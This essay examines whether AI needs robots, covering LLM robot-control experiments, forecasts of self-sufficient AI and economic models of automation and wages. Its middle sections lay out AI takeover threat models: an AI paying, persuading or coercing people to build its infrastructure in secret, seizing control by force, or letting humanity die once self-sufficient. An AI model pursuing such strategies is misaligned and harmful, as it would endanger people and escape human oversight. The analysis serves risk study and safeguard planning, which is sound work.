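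Inference Magazine also argues that AI could not develop better hardware by thought alone. Researchers are working on artificial skin and new kinds of muscle, and simulation is a poor substitute for testing whether a material survives a month of intense use. A reader replied that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so a much smarter AI could operate the robots that already exist. Both points can be true, because better control would bring existing robots to the limits of their hardware, perhaps very quickly, but improving that hardware would still take physical experiments.

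### Does skill at a desk carry over to robots?

The weakest step in Binder's argument is the one from remote work to physical skill, and researchers can now test it. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control robots without training it on them. The model received camera images, chose a movement, and used images of the result to choose the next one. On real robots it succeeded in 40% of attempts. It could reliably pick things up and put them down but failed completely at some tasks with tighter constraints.

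It was much better at understanding what to do than at doing it. Across five sets of mostly simulated tests, it succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depended on interpreting the instructions, but in only 36% of attempts at tasks that required precision. On a new set of simulated tasks designed to be easy to understand but hard to carry out, such as turning an object while moving it, it succeeded in 11% of attempts.

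One result supports Cotra's argument but is awkward for Binder's. On a simulated humanoid with jointed fingers, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19% of the time, while the best model trained on robot data succeeded 60.5% of the time. Both models controlled the same hands, so better control alone could have roughly tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate. But the better control came from training on robot data, and GPT-6 Astra's general intelligence did not make up for the lack of that training.

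Binder claims only that AGI could learn to operate robots, and there is also some evidence of such learning. Zhou and colleagues chose five difficult tasks and gave the model a worked example of each, with video frames, written steps and a record of the robot's movements, and its success rate rose from 64% to 86%. Touch data helped even more. On five other simulated tasks, the model succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone and 50% when it also received force readings as text. A general model could therefore make some use of touch without a vast library of touch recordings, though Brooks may still be right that touch is essential.

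*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined individual movements to see where the same model went wrong. The model had to state its intention before each action. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, but this figure counts only actions that contradicted the stated intention, so it misses mistaken plans that the model carried out as stated. Failed grasps were the most common problem. Three in five of them happened as the gripper closed, typically because it was slightly too high or too far to one side.

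The model later recovered from 58% of its failures, which is encouraging for work in messy places. But it recovered from only about a third of its failures at alignment, the skill needed to fit a pipe into a threaded joint, and extra attempts did not help. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-6 Astra also graded the actions itself. It agreed with human graders about 80% of the time at first, and more than 90% after they reconsidered the disagreements.

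Software engineers can get robots to do better, given time. In *CaP-X* (2026), human experts wrote control programs for a set of test tasks and reached an average success rate of 88.5%. The programs for lifting or stacking a cube took less than a day to write, but those for inserting a peg or passing an object between two arms took two to three weeks each. Writing such programs is remote work, so an AI that could do every remote job could do it too, probably much faster. To replace a plumber, the AI would have to write new programs for each new bathroom while the customer waited.

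Speed is already a problem. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 28 minutes per task on the slowest set of tests, more than ten times as long as models built for robots took. Binder expects large models to make decisions while smaller, faster ones control fine movements, and several robotics companies already combine the two.

GPT-6 Astra cannot do every remote job, so its failures don't refute Binder, but they show how much his conclusion depends on what "every remote job" includes. If it includes flying drones and operating surgical robots, an AI that can do every remote job can control machines almost by definition. An AI that had replaced most accountants, programmers and lawyers might still be far from doing every remote job in that sense. Binder admits that such an AI is logically possible but doubts that AI will develop that way. GPT-6 Astra nearly always reaches for the intended object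 but often fails to grip it, which is some evidence that AI could develop that way, at least for a while.

### How soon is soon?

Nobody has measured how long the gap between AGI and capable robots would be. Binder separates the time needed to work out which machines to build from the time needed to build enough of them. He expects the building to take several years anyway, and thinks AI systems could use those years to find out where the first robots fail and design better ones. His calculations of how fast a robot economy could grow do not test that claim, because they assume physical labour has already been automated. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows that such rapid growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

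Others who expect a short gap have little more evidence for it. The newsletter Second Thoughts claimed that highly capable robots would follow AI that can do knowledge work "within a few years at most". When a reader questioned this, the author replied that it was an intuition, based partly on rapid recent progress in robot software.

The gap may also depend on when AGI arrives. Companies are developing robots now, and Binder thinks that if AGI came in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work and factories could be much more automated than today's. If AI could do all office work by 2028, it would have far fewer machines to control, and people might have to do most of the physical work for longer.

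## Which kinds of AI takeover need robots

If AI learns to do all office work while robots are still scarce, people will still do most of the physical work, including the work that keeps AI running. They will staff power stations, replace broken equipment in data centres and mine the raw materials for new chips. An AI that needed those people could not kill them all without destroying itself. It might still be able to take control of them, since human rulers have always depended on other people's work. A shortage of robots therefore delays a takeover that kills everyone much more than one that keeps people alive and working.

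### Why killing everyone would be self-destructive

Ajeya Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" in a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence because people were using "AGI" so loosely that forecasts of it meant little. Self-sufficient AI is a population of AI systems that could keep multiplying indefinitely without people, using its own chips, factories, power stations and robots.

To avoid powering down, such a population would first need robots to repair, and eventually replace, the electricity supply and the data centres. The AI systems could multiply for a while on their existing chips by developing smaller or more efficient versions of themselves. Once those improvements ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. To keep growing for long, they would also have to find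 substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

AI's self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Suppose AI could run a power station by operating robots, but people still did the job. If all humans died, the AI would have to build and install the robots before the grid failed. Cotra thinks it might struggle, though it might find a creative solution. She expects a confusing period in which AI does most of the research, many robots are at work, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers could be replaced.

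An AI that killed everyone before that point would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI systems to wipe out humanity without also destroying themselves. The argument assumes that the AI needs to survive, as it would for almost any long-term goal. It does not rule out an attack by an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, wrongly believed it could manage alone, or was obeying a person who wanted everyone dead.

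Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a team of three that tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. In his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports that the team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while the other two could in principle kill everyone but would be immensely hard to bring about.

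The team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without human support. The last requirement follows from how many people there are and how widely they are scattered. A disaster that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. Even an AI without a goal of surviving would therefore have to keep acting against the survivors after society had begun to collapse, when the people who maintained its computers would be dead or in hiding.

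Cotra's self-sufficient AI must be able to replace its chips indefinitely, while an AI whose only goal was human extinction would need power, computers and some machinery only until the last survivors died. Stockpiled parts and fuel might cover some of that time. RAND's condition is therefore weaker than Cotra's, and AI could meet it sooner, although Vermeer doesn't estimate how long the AI would have to last or how many robots it would need. His team also had to reason about hypothetical cases, because nobody can test its conclusions. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

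### Cotra's dates

In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She said that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

In April, Cotra (2026) set out more detailed milestones in *Six milestones for AI automation*, which asks what would happen to an industry's output if everyone who worked in it stopped. She calls the earliest threshold adequacy, the point at which machines could produce anything at all by themselves. Farm machinery is far from reaching it. Harvests might fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, but they would fall by 100% if the farmers stopped work, because tractors can't farm by themselves.

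AI reaches parity in an industry when losing it would slow the industry down more than losing all the people would. People could still be better at many important tasks then, and removing them would still reduce output. AI reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. This has already happened in chess, where a human partner now adds expense without improving the computer's play.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything that goes into making and running AI systems, such as chip factories, their equipment suppliers and power stations. Research is almost entirely cognitive work, and production includes the physical work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median dates for parity in each. Together with her own description of the sequence, they imply roughly these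 dates:

| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | Before mid-2032 |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within about a year of parity | After mid-2032 |

Cotra was unsure even about the first of these. Her best guess in April was that AI agents would get badly stuck if they replaced all the human researchers at an AI company, and that progress would stop within weeks. But she would not have been shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. Nobody would find out, because no company would hand its research over to AI systems that might barely manage it.

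She argues that the wait between research and production would be short because parity in research would give AI companies the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. Those companies could then develop AI systems that need far less data to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, run mines and make chips. After that, she thinks, automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Lee's objections about worn-out motors and slow manufacturing apply to this last step.

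The post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives later medians of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a broader kind of production parity that includes the ability to win wars. It also warns against reading the gap between two medians as the expected delay. Every milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median back further than the typical wait would. For example, the post's median date for AI that beats top human experts at remote work is about 3.5 years after its median date for research parity, but its median estimate of the time between the two is only about 1.75 years. The roughly two and a half years between Cotra's parity dates may therefore overstate how long she expects physical work to hold AI back.

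Of the six milestones, adequacy in production is the closest to self-sufficiency, but it could fall slightly short. A chip industry that barely functioned without people might make fewer chips each year than wore out, and the AI population would shrink. Supremacy in production is far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could very easily take over the world if they wanted to.

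Cotra's predicted dates for automating research may be too late. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Part of that progress comes from using more computing power, so better methods must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power are about equally important, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

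A few days later, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is similar to Cotra's research parity, which she had expected in early 2030.

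Even if research speeds up, physical work such as pouring concrete and winding motors still has to be done. If the expected date for automating research has moved up by two or three years, and the date for automating production by less, there will be a longer period when AI systems are much better than people at planning and research but still depend on them for physical work. That dependence is some reassurance about extinction, but the same period could be the most dangerous one for losing control of AI.

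### Taking control while people do the work

Cotra thinks AI could take control while it still depended on people for physical work. It could also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure it would need, perhaps in secret. She therefore argues against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

The simplest way for an AI to get people to work for it would be to pay them. If it had access to money, it could hire contractors much as any company does. Most of the people who build and power data centres have no say in what the computers do, and an electrician wiring a new data centre has little reason to ask whether a person or an AI system approved the order. The AI could also persuade people that its plans were good for them or their country, or threaten them once it controlled things they depended on.

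Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in his well-known 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity without having robot bodies at the start. He deliberately assumed systems only about as capable as people. By his estimate, whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together against humanity, they could recruit human allies and set up computers where nobody could easily switch them off. The argument depends mainly on the number of copies and on their working together, and both are open to dispute.

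*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) shows the order in which this might happen. In the worse of its two endings, people give more and more authority to an AI that seems to be serving them, partly because they fear losing a race with China. They let it set up the factories that build its robots, and it kills people only after it has stopped needing them. The scenario is weak evidence that events will happen this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would come next, and even when they published it, their median forecasts for AGI were somewhat later than 2027. But it shows that AI could gain control first, then build robots, and only later become able to survive without people. In that case, a shortage of robots would delay the deaths by years but would not delay the loss of control.

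According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many people are sceptical, and Christiano wants a pause in AI development to prevent such a takeover. If AI systems did take over that soon, they would have few useful robots, so people would have to do nearly all of the physical work for some time afterwards.

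The main objection is that an AI that depends on human workers gives them power over it. Strikes and mutinies have brought down human rulers, and an AI ruler would have to go years without a large part of its workforce refusing to work. RAND's list of requirements includes persuading people to help and to conceal what is happening, which becomes harder as more people are involved. Lee hopes that people would refuse to work under an AI's direction.

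Workers might not get a clear chance to refuse. They can resist a takeover only if they know about it, and they would need to act together, since a single technician who walked out could be replaced. Stopping the AI might also mean shutting down hospitals, payments and food deliveries that had come to rely on it. Many dictators have stayed in power even when most people wanted them gone, because each person was safer going to work than staying at home.

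An AI could also take over by force. If it faced organised resistance, it would need weapons and people or machines to use them. Widespread military robots would make a forcible takeover much easier, but a lack of robots does not rule one out, since human soldiers have carried out coups for people they rarely met. People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI seizing power, if governments no longer needed their work.

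Takeover with human labour therefore looks possible but insecure. An AI that relied on tens of millions of people would keep control only while they cooperated, and a takeover, as defined here, has to last. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to build robots. Cotra thinks this could help people catch an attempt early, because a current model that tried to take over would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and its overseers could look for signs of that.

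### How many people AI needs

Because AI's dependence on people comes in degrees, Cotra wants someone to measure it. In her debate with Lee, she called for a detailed map of what people and machines each do at every step of the AI supply chain, including at TSMC and in power generation. The map would show how many people "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs" and improve on her guess that AI needs tens of millions of people.

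Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether the number of human workers an AI would still need is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Ten million people are about one in 800 of everyone alive. An AI that had openly turned against humanity could hardly find that many willing helpers and would struggle to guard that many unwilling ones. Five thousand people are about one in 1.6 million. At that level, Cotra says, a small group of defectors or coerced workers becomes a serious part of takeover scenarios. The AI could then let almost everyone else die even if it were not fully self-sufficient.

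The tens of millions of people who support AI today do it for wages, and most would probably carry on if they did not know that anything had changed. Their number matters more once they find out and try to stop, because it shows how many of them the AI would have to keep working.

It also matters who those people are. Cotra distinguishes workers with specialist knowledge from workers an AI could direct because it already has the knowledge. If chip factories still relied on what a few thousand engineers in Taiwan had in their heads, those engineers could do a lot of damage by refusing to work. If the AI could talk any healthy adult through the same job, it could replace the engineers. AI might therefore become less dependent on any particular group of people long before it needed fewer people overall.

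The need for robots also depends on how many AI systems there are. Cotra has in mind a supply chain that supports millions of them and keeps growing. A smaller population running on existing chips would still need electricity, cooling and repairs, but it could do without mines and chip factories for a while. The AI systems could use that time to build robots if they had enough people to help.

Lee doubts that the number can fall to thousands, because the leftover tasks are spread all over the world. But his count covers everything a modern civilisation uses. AI systems could do without much of that, including most services by Binder's calculations, though they would still need mines, cables and heavy construction.

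Lee also argued that if an AI needed to replace only 1,000 workers, it could use bad humanoid robots that broke down once a week, and keep repairing or replacing them. If each robot cost $1 million, like the prototype he imagined earlier in the debate, and the AI threw it away after a week, this would cost about $52 billion a year, less than the AI industry already spends on data centres. Replacing a million workers would cost $52 trillion a year, a large part of the world's annual output.

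Lee's argument suggests that AI is unlikely to depend on just a few thousand people for long. While AI needs millions of people, robots have to be cheap and durable to replace them. If it ever needed only thousands, expensive and unreliable robots would be enough, and AI could become self-sufficient soon afterwards. People who waited until then to worry might have little time left. Lee and Cotra can only guess how many people AI needs today.

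### Whether slow robots buy time

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has argued that bottlenecks slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Most benefits depend on completing a whole chain of tasks. A company can use AI to design a hospital in an afternoon and still wait years for builders and plumbers to finish it. Doing harm may require only tasks that AI is already good at, because an attacker can choose a method that avoids the slow ones. For example, an AI could break into computer systems or deceive officials without waiting for any physical work. If Jones is right, the dangerous period could begin while economic change is still slow, before AI has made most people noticeably richer.

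In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that, all else being equal, faster growth in robots and factories would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Slower growth should therefore delay a takeover somewhat. They also expect rapid growth to give a country that leads in AI and robotics a decisive military advantage. Governments that feared falling behind might then give AI systems control of factories and weapons before anyone had good reason to trust those systems.

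But employers could create a different risk while robots are scarce. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first of their three stages to be AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch them work and advise each of them in real time. AI would also coordinate large projects and eventually direct production. Companies would do this because it was profitable, and it could keep many people in work. It would also give an AI much of what it would need to rule through human workers, including detailed knowledge of what each of them was doing.

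Nobody knows whether that danger would outweigh the safety gained from having fewer robots. The answer would depend a lot on whether people could still overrule the AI's instructions and understood the work well enough to do it without them.

A delay in developing robot plumbers would also have a limited effect on takeover timelines, because no takeover requires AI to fix household pipes. Plumbing matters here mainly as a sign of what robots can do elsewhere. If poor dexterity and frequent breakdowns keep robots from doing plumbing, the same problems will probably slow the automation of mines, power stations and chip factories, though less so where engineers can redesign the workplace.

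| Kind of takeover | Physical automation it needs | Whether a slow plumber-robot delays it |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and survives indefinitely | Self-sufficient AI, with machines for power, mining, chipmaking and their own repair | Probably, if the same weaknesses hold back industrial robots |
| AI kills everyone but does not survive for long | Enough machinery to keep going until the last survivors die | Somewhat, though stockpiles could replace some of the robots |
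| AI keeps a few thousand workers and lets everyone else die | Nearly everything in the AI supply chain | Probably, by almost as much as in the first case |
| AI takes control by force | Military machines, or people willing to fight for it | Only partly, since soldiers could do the fighting |
| AI takes control while paid, persuaded or coerced people do the physical work | Little or none at first | Hardly at all, though it could delay the point at which people lose the power to strike |

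## The case that tasks machines cannot do will keep people employed

A few tasks that machines cannot do might keep a lot of people in work, though they would give people little protection against an AI takeover. Producing almost anything takes many different tasks, and doing much more of one is not much use without more of the others. If AI made architects' work free, people would want more buildings, and someone would still have to fit the pipes in each one. The tasks left to people would limit how much the whole economy could produce, so employers might pay a lot to get them done.

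### Weak links

Two Stanford economists, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), turned this idea into a model of the US economy. In its simplest form, total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where Y is total output and Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, and mostly use 0.3. Every task is then essential. If the economy had an infinite amount of every task except one, total output would equal the amount of that last task, which they call a weak link.

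Suppose a house needs only design and plumbing, in equal parts, and σ is 1/2. With the same amount of plumbing, ten times as much design would raise output by 82%, and infinite design would only double the original output.

Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A machine can therefore replace a worker completely at one task while making everyone else's tasks more valuable.

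The assumption that σ is below 1 has some support. Most estimates of how easily equipment replaces labour across the economy are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the number for individual tasks must be lower still. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people now spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they would if it were only one of many things they needed.

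To find out how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines were doing in each decade. Searching the literature on every industry by hand would have been a huge job, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each one and estimate how far firms had automated them. By its estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In every sector they studied, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least three percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs.

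Better machines raise productivity much less if they keep doing the same tasks than if they take on new ones. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared. Their results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks were automated, and they call using those estimates "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' productivity in private business could have grown as little as 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers', instead of 3.6.

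They then ran the model forward, with automation producing new ideas and those ideas allowing more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in business generally, US growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines in every industry improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster path was not meant to match the present, since it starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the normal US rate. In updated simulations that Jones showed in a May 2026 talk, growth on the faster path was 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

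In the simulations, workers eventually receive practically all income if people always have to do a few essential tasks, but owners of capital receive all of it if machines can do every task. In the slower simulation, whether machines will ever be able to do the last 3% of tasks makes no visible difference to growth for 75 years, so people could not tell from growth figures which outcome was coming. The outcome that favors workers also requires the last human tasks to be essential, which the economist Pascual Restrepo disputes in a rival model.

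### If office work became free

The model gives a simple formula for what would happen if AI made some tasks free and unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of national income, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

When σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the expression simplifies to 1/(1 − s). Remote work earns about 46% of US wages. If wages are 60% of national income, s is 0.46 × 0.6, or about 0.28, and output rises by about 38%. Even better AI would not raise output further, because office work would already be free and the amount of physical work would limit output.

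This is an illustration and not a forecast. It assumes that AI does all remote work at no cost but does not invent better machines, and that the amount of physical work stays the same. The gain also depends heavily on σ, rising from 15% if σ is 0.3 to 163% if σ is 0.75. In a similar calculation by Jones, covered in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and output rises by 19%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2.

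A gain of 15% or 38% would be small for such a drastic change. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. But in the 38% case, more than a third of American workers would have nothing to do. Many of them would look for physical work, which would raise output further and change what plumbers earn.

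### More demand for plumbers, and more plumbers

If office work became free, each hour of plumbing would be worth more, because people could afford more buildings and every building would need pipes. But plumbers would also have to compete with accountants who had lost their jobs.

The same example can show how large these two effects might be. If everyone who could work from home took a physical job instead, the physical workforce would grow by about 60%. Suppose the newcomers are as good as the people already there, and that the other 40% of national income pays for equipment and buildings, which nobody can do without. Pay for physical work then changes as follows:

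| After office work becomes free | Change in physical workers' pay if σ is 0.5 | If σ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No office workers take physical jobs | +91% | +59% |
| All of them do, with no extra equipment | +9% | −44% |
| All of them do, and equipment also grows by 60% | +91% | +59% |

A plumber's pay could nearly double or fall by almost half, depending on how many people join the trade and whether there are enough vans, tools and building sites for them. Former office workers would do worse than plumbers. Even if pay for physical work rose by 9%, those who moved into it would earn about a quarter less than before, because physical jobs pay less on average. The real changes would probably be less extreme, since some people would retire or retrain slowly and firms would build at least some equipment.

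*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), studies the same two forces in more detail. One force comes from AI research and the other from economics, and Kording and Marinescu hoped to get the two fields to argue about measurable numbers. Their model divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do virtually, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching because someone has to be there. The model assumes that workers can move freely between the sectors, so everyone earns the same wage.

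As AI takes over intelligence tasks, it raises total output, which pushes wages up. Kording and Marinescu call this the scale effect. AI also moves workers into physical jobs, where each additional person adds less than the one before, and this reallocation effect pushes wages down. With their standard settings, wages rise at first because the productivity gains outweigh the effect of crowding, then fall as most people lose their intelligence tasks and compete for the same physical work.

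An early rise in plumbers' pay would therefore be poor evidence that the rise would last. The share of workers in the intelligence sector might give a better warning of falling wages. In this model, automation can lower wages only when that share is falling, although wages may still rise as it falls.

The fall in wages is less certain because the model's standard settings keep the amount of AI fixed while AI takes over more tasks. When Kording and Marinescu instead let the amount of AI double every six months, wages rose throughout the automation of intelligence work and levelled off some time after it was complete. In this model, losing tasks to AI lowers wages, but having much more AI to do those tasks raises them by making physical work more productive. Physical workers such as plumbers could therefore do better with very fast AI progress than with slow progress, as long as it doesn't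 produce robots.

Kording and Marinescu also find that wages fall more steeply late in the automation process when virtual products can easily replace physical ones. For example, if an AI on a phone could talk homeowners through fixing their own taps, plumbers would lose customers just as former office workers were entering the trade. They suggest taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services while automation is under way, and investing in physical equipment for the new manual workers to use. The second suggestion fits the table above, where extra equipment turned a small rise or a large fall into a large rise.

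Most of the model's settings are illustrative, so it is more useful for explaining why wages might rise and then fall than for predicting that they will. People also still do most physical work in the model, and Kording and Marinescu think robots will get cheaper much more slowly than AI.

Moving from office work to construction is also much harder than their model assumes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, does account for the difficulty a software engineer may have in becoming an electrician. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations is then 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, pay in all other occupations is 34% higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

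In this scenario, slow retraining helps existing plumbers but hurts people trying to become plumbers. The plumbers' advantage is temporary, because everyone in the model earns the same wage once all the adjustments are over, and that wage is usually higher than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely the scenario is. Their analysis stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out advances in robotics.

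### When AI takes over part of a job

Jobs can have weak links too, where one task done badly spoils the whole result. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, writes that nobody wants a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993, and Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied it to workers who lose some of their tasks to machines.

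In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker can spend longer on the rest. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a plumber's job consists of diagnosis, repair and paperwork, and the plumber does each to 90% of the best possible quality. The whole job is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73% of a perfect one. If AI does the paperwork equally well, and the plumber uses the spare time to raise diagnosis and repair to 95%, the job is worth 81%. But if the AI's paperwork reaches only 50%, the job is worth 45% even with the better diagnosis and repair, and no sensible firm would use the AI.

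Gans and Goldfarb find that it can make sense to automate several tasks together or none at all, which is one reason firms may adopt AI in sudden jumps even when it improves smoothly. Workers' income can rise while AI does only part of their job, because automating some tasks makes the remaining ones more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb therefore think many estimates of occupations' exposure to AI exaggerate job losses, because the estimates add up the tasks AI could do as if automating one had no effect on the value of the others.

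Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and their pay is higher. Jones argues that this is because they do more than read scans, so automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay. He expects Uber drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

Even if each worker earns more, there may be fewer jobs, as with the complaint letters that Hinton's niece answers. O-ring production would protect plumbers as a group only if customers wanted much more plumbing when it got better or cheaper.

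The human part of a job may also keep shrinking. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that the steps AI performs tend to come one after another, and that AI is more likely to do a step if it already does a neighbouring one. An accountant whose one remaining step falls between automated ones may therefore soon lose it too. They also found less automation in jobs where the steps suited to AI are scattered. This should help plumbers, who alternate between desk work and physical work as they give a quote, open up a wall, work out what is wrong, order a part and fit it.

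### How long the last tasks would last

The main reply is Binder's calculation that if machines take over 19 of 20 tasks, the workers who did them move to the last one and production can grow twentyfold.

Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a much smaller number than Binder's. If machines could do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks, output would be multiplied by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. The number is smaller because the formula keeps the amount of the last task fixed, whereas Binder moves 20 times as many people into it. His calculation holds even if the tasks cannot replace each other at all. But it requires that the freed workers can do the last task and have the equipment for it, and the table of plumbers' pay shows what could happen otherwise.

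Binder's argument about growth seems encouraging for jobs at first. As production grew towards twenty times its old level, the one remaining task would need more and more people, until it employed everyone. But there could be mass unemployment along the way. If machines quickly took over the other 19 tasks and production had only doubled, employers would need a tenth of the original workforce.

So the number of jobs depends on how quickly production grows compared with how quickly engineers automate the remaining tasks. Twentyfold growth would take about 150 years at 2% a year, the rate at which US income per person has grown since 1870. It would take a little over four years if physical output doubled every year, as Binder calculates it could in a fully automated economy. The jobs would take generations to appear at the slower rate, leaving most people waiting for them, while at the faster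 rate engineers might automate the last tasks soon after the jobs arrived.

Binder and Jones also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because he expects manufactured goods to become extremely cheap. He accepts that babysitting and other human services would become expensive by comparison, which economists call cost disease. Factories could therefore double their output every year while the total money value of output grew much more slowly. People might still spend most of their income on the few things machines couldn't provide.

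### Whether the past is a good guide

The model's slow growth depends on automation continuing roughly as it has before. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different tasks. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% on the economists' fastest path.

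Nearly all of that disagreement is about robots. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. If so, there would still be weak links, such as energy, but most of them would not be human, so the elasticity of substitution would have no bearing on jobs.

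This objection is right about what would follow from capable robots, but much weaker on when they will arrive. It assumes that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones. That has not happened yet, as robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra still fail at most tasks that require precision. Kording and Marinescu also cite a 2021 estimate that the average price of an industrial robot would fall from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5% a year. AI prices, by contrast, have been halving about every six months. The past may therefore be a reasonable guide to physical work such as plumbing, even if it is a poor guide to office work, at least until better AI starts to speed up robotics.

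Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies a different weakness in Jones and Tonetti's model, which assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks together. In reality, a task that held back the whole economy would be extremely valuable to automate, so companies would concentrate their research on it. If plumbers became scarce and expensive enough, their high pay would attract engineers to build the machines that replaced them. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation allows for faster progress in general, but it doesn't direct that progress at the tasks that hold the economy back. The model also leaves out AI systems that act as additional workers or improve themselves.

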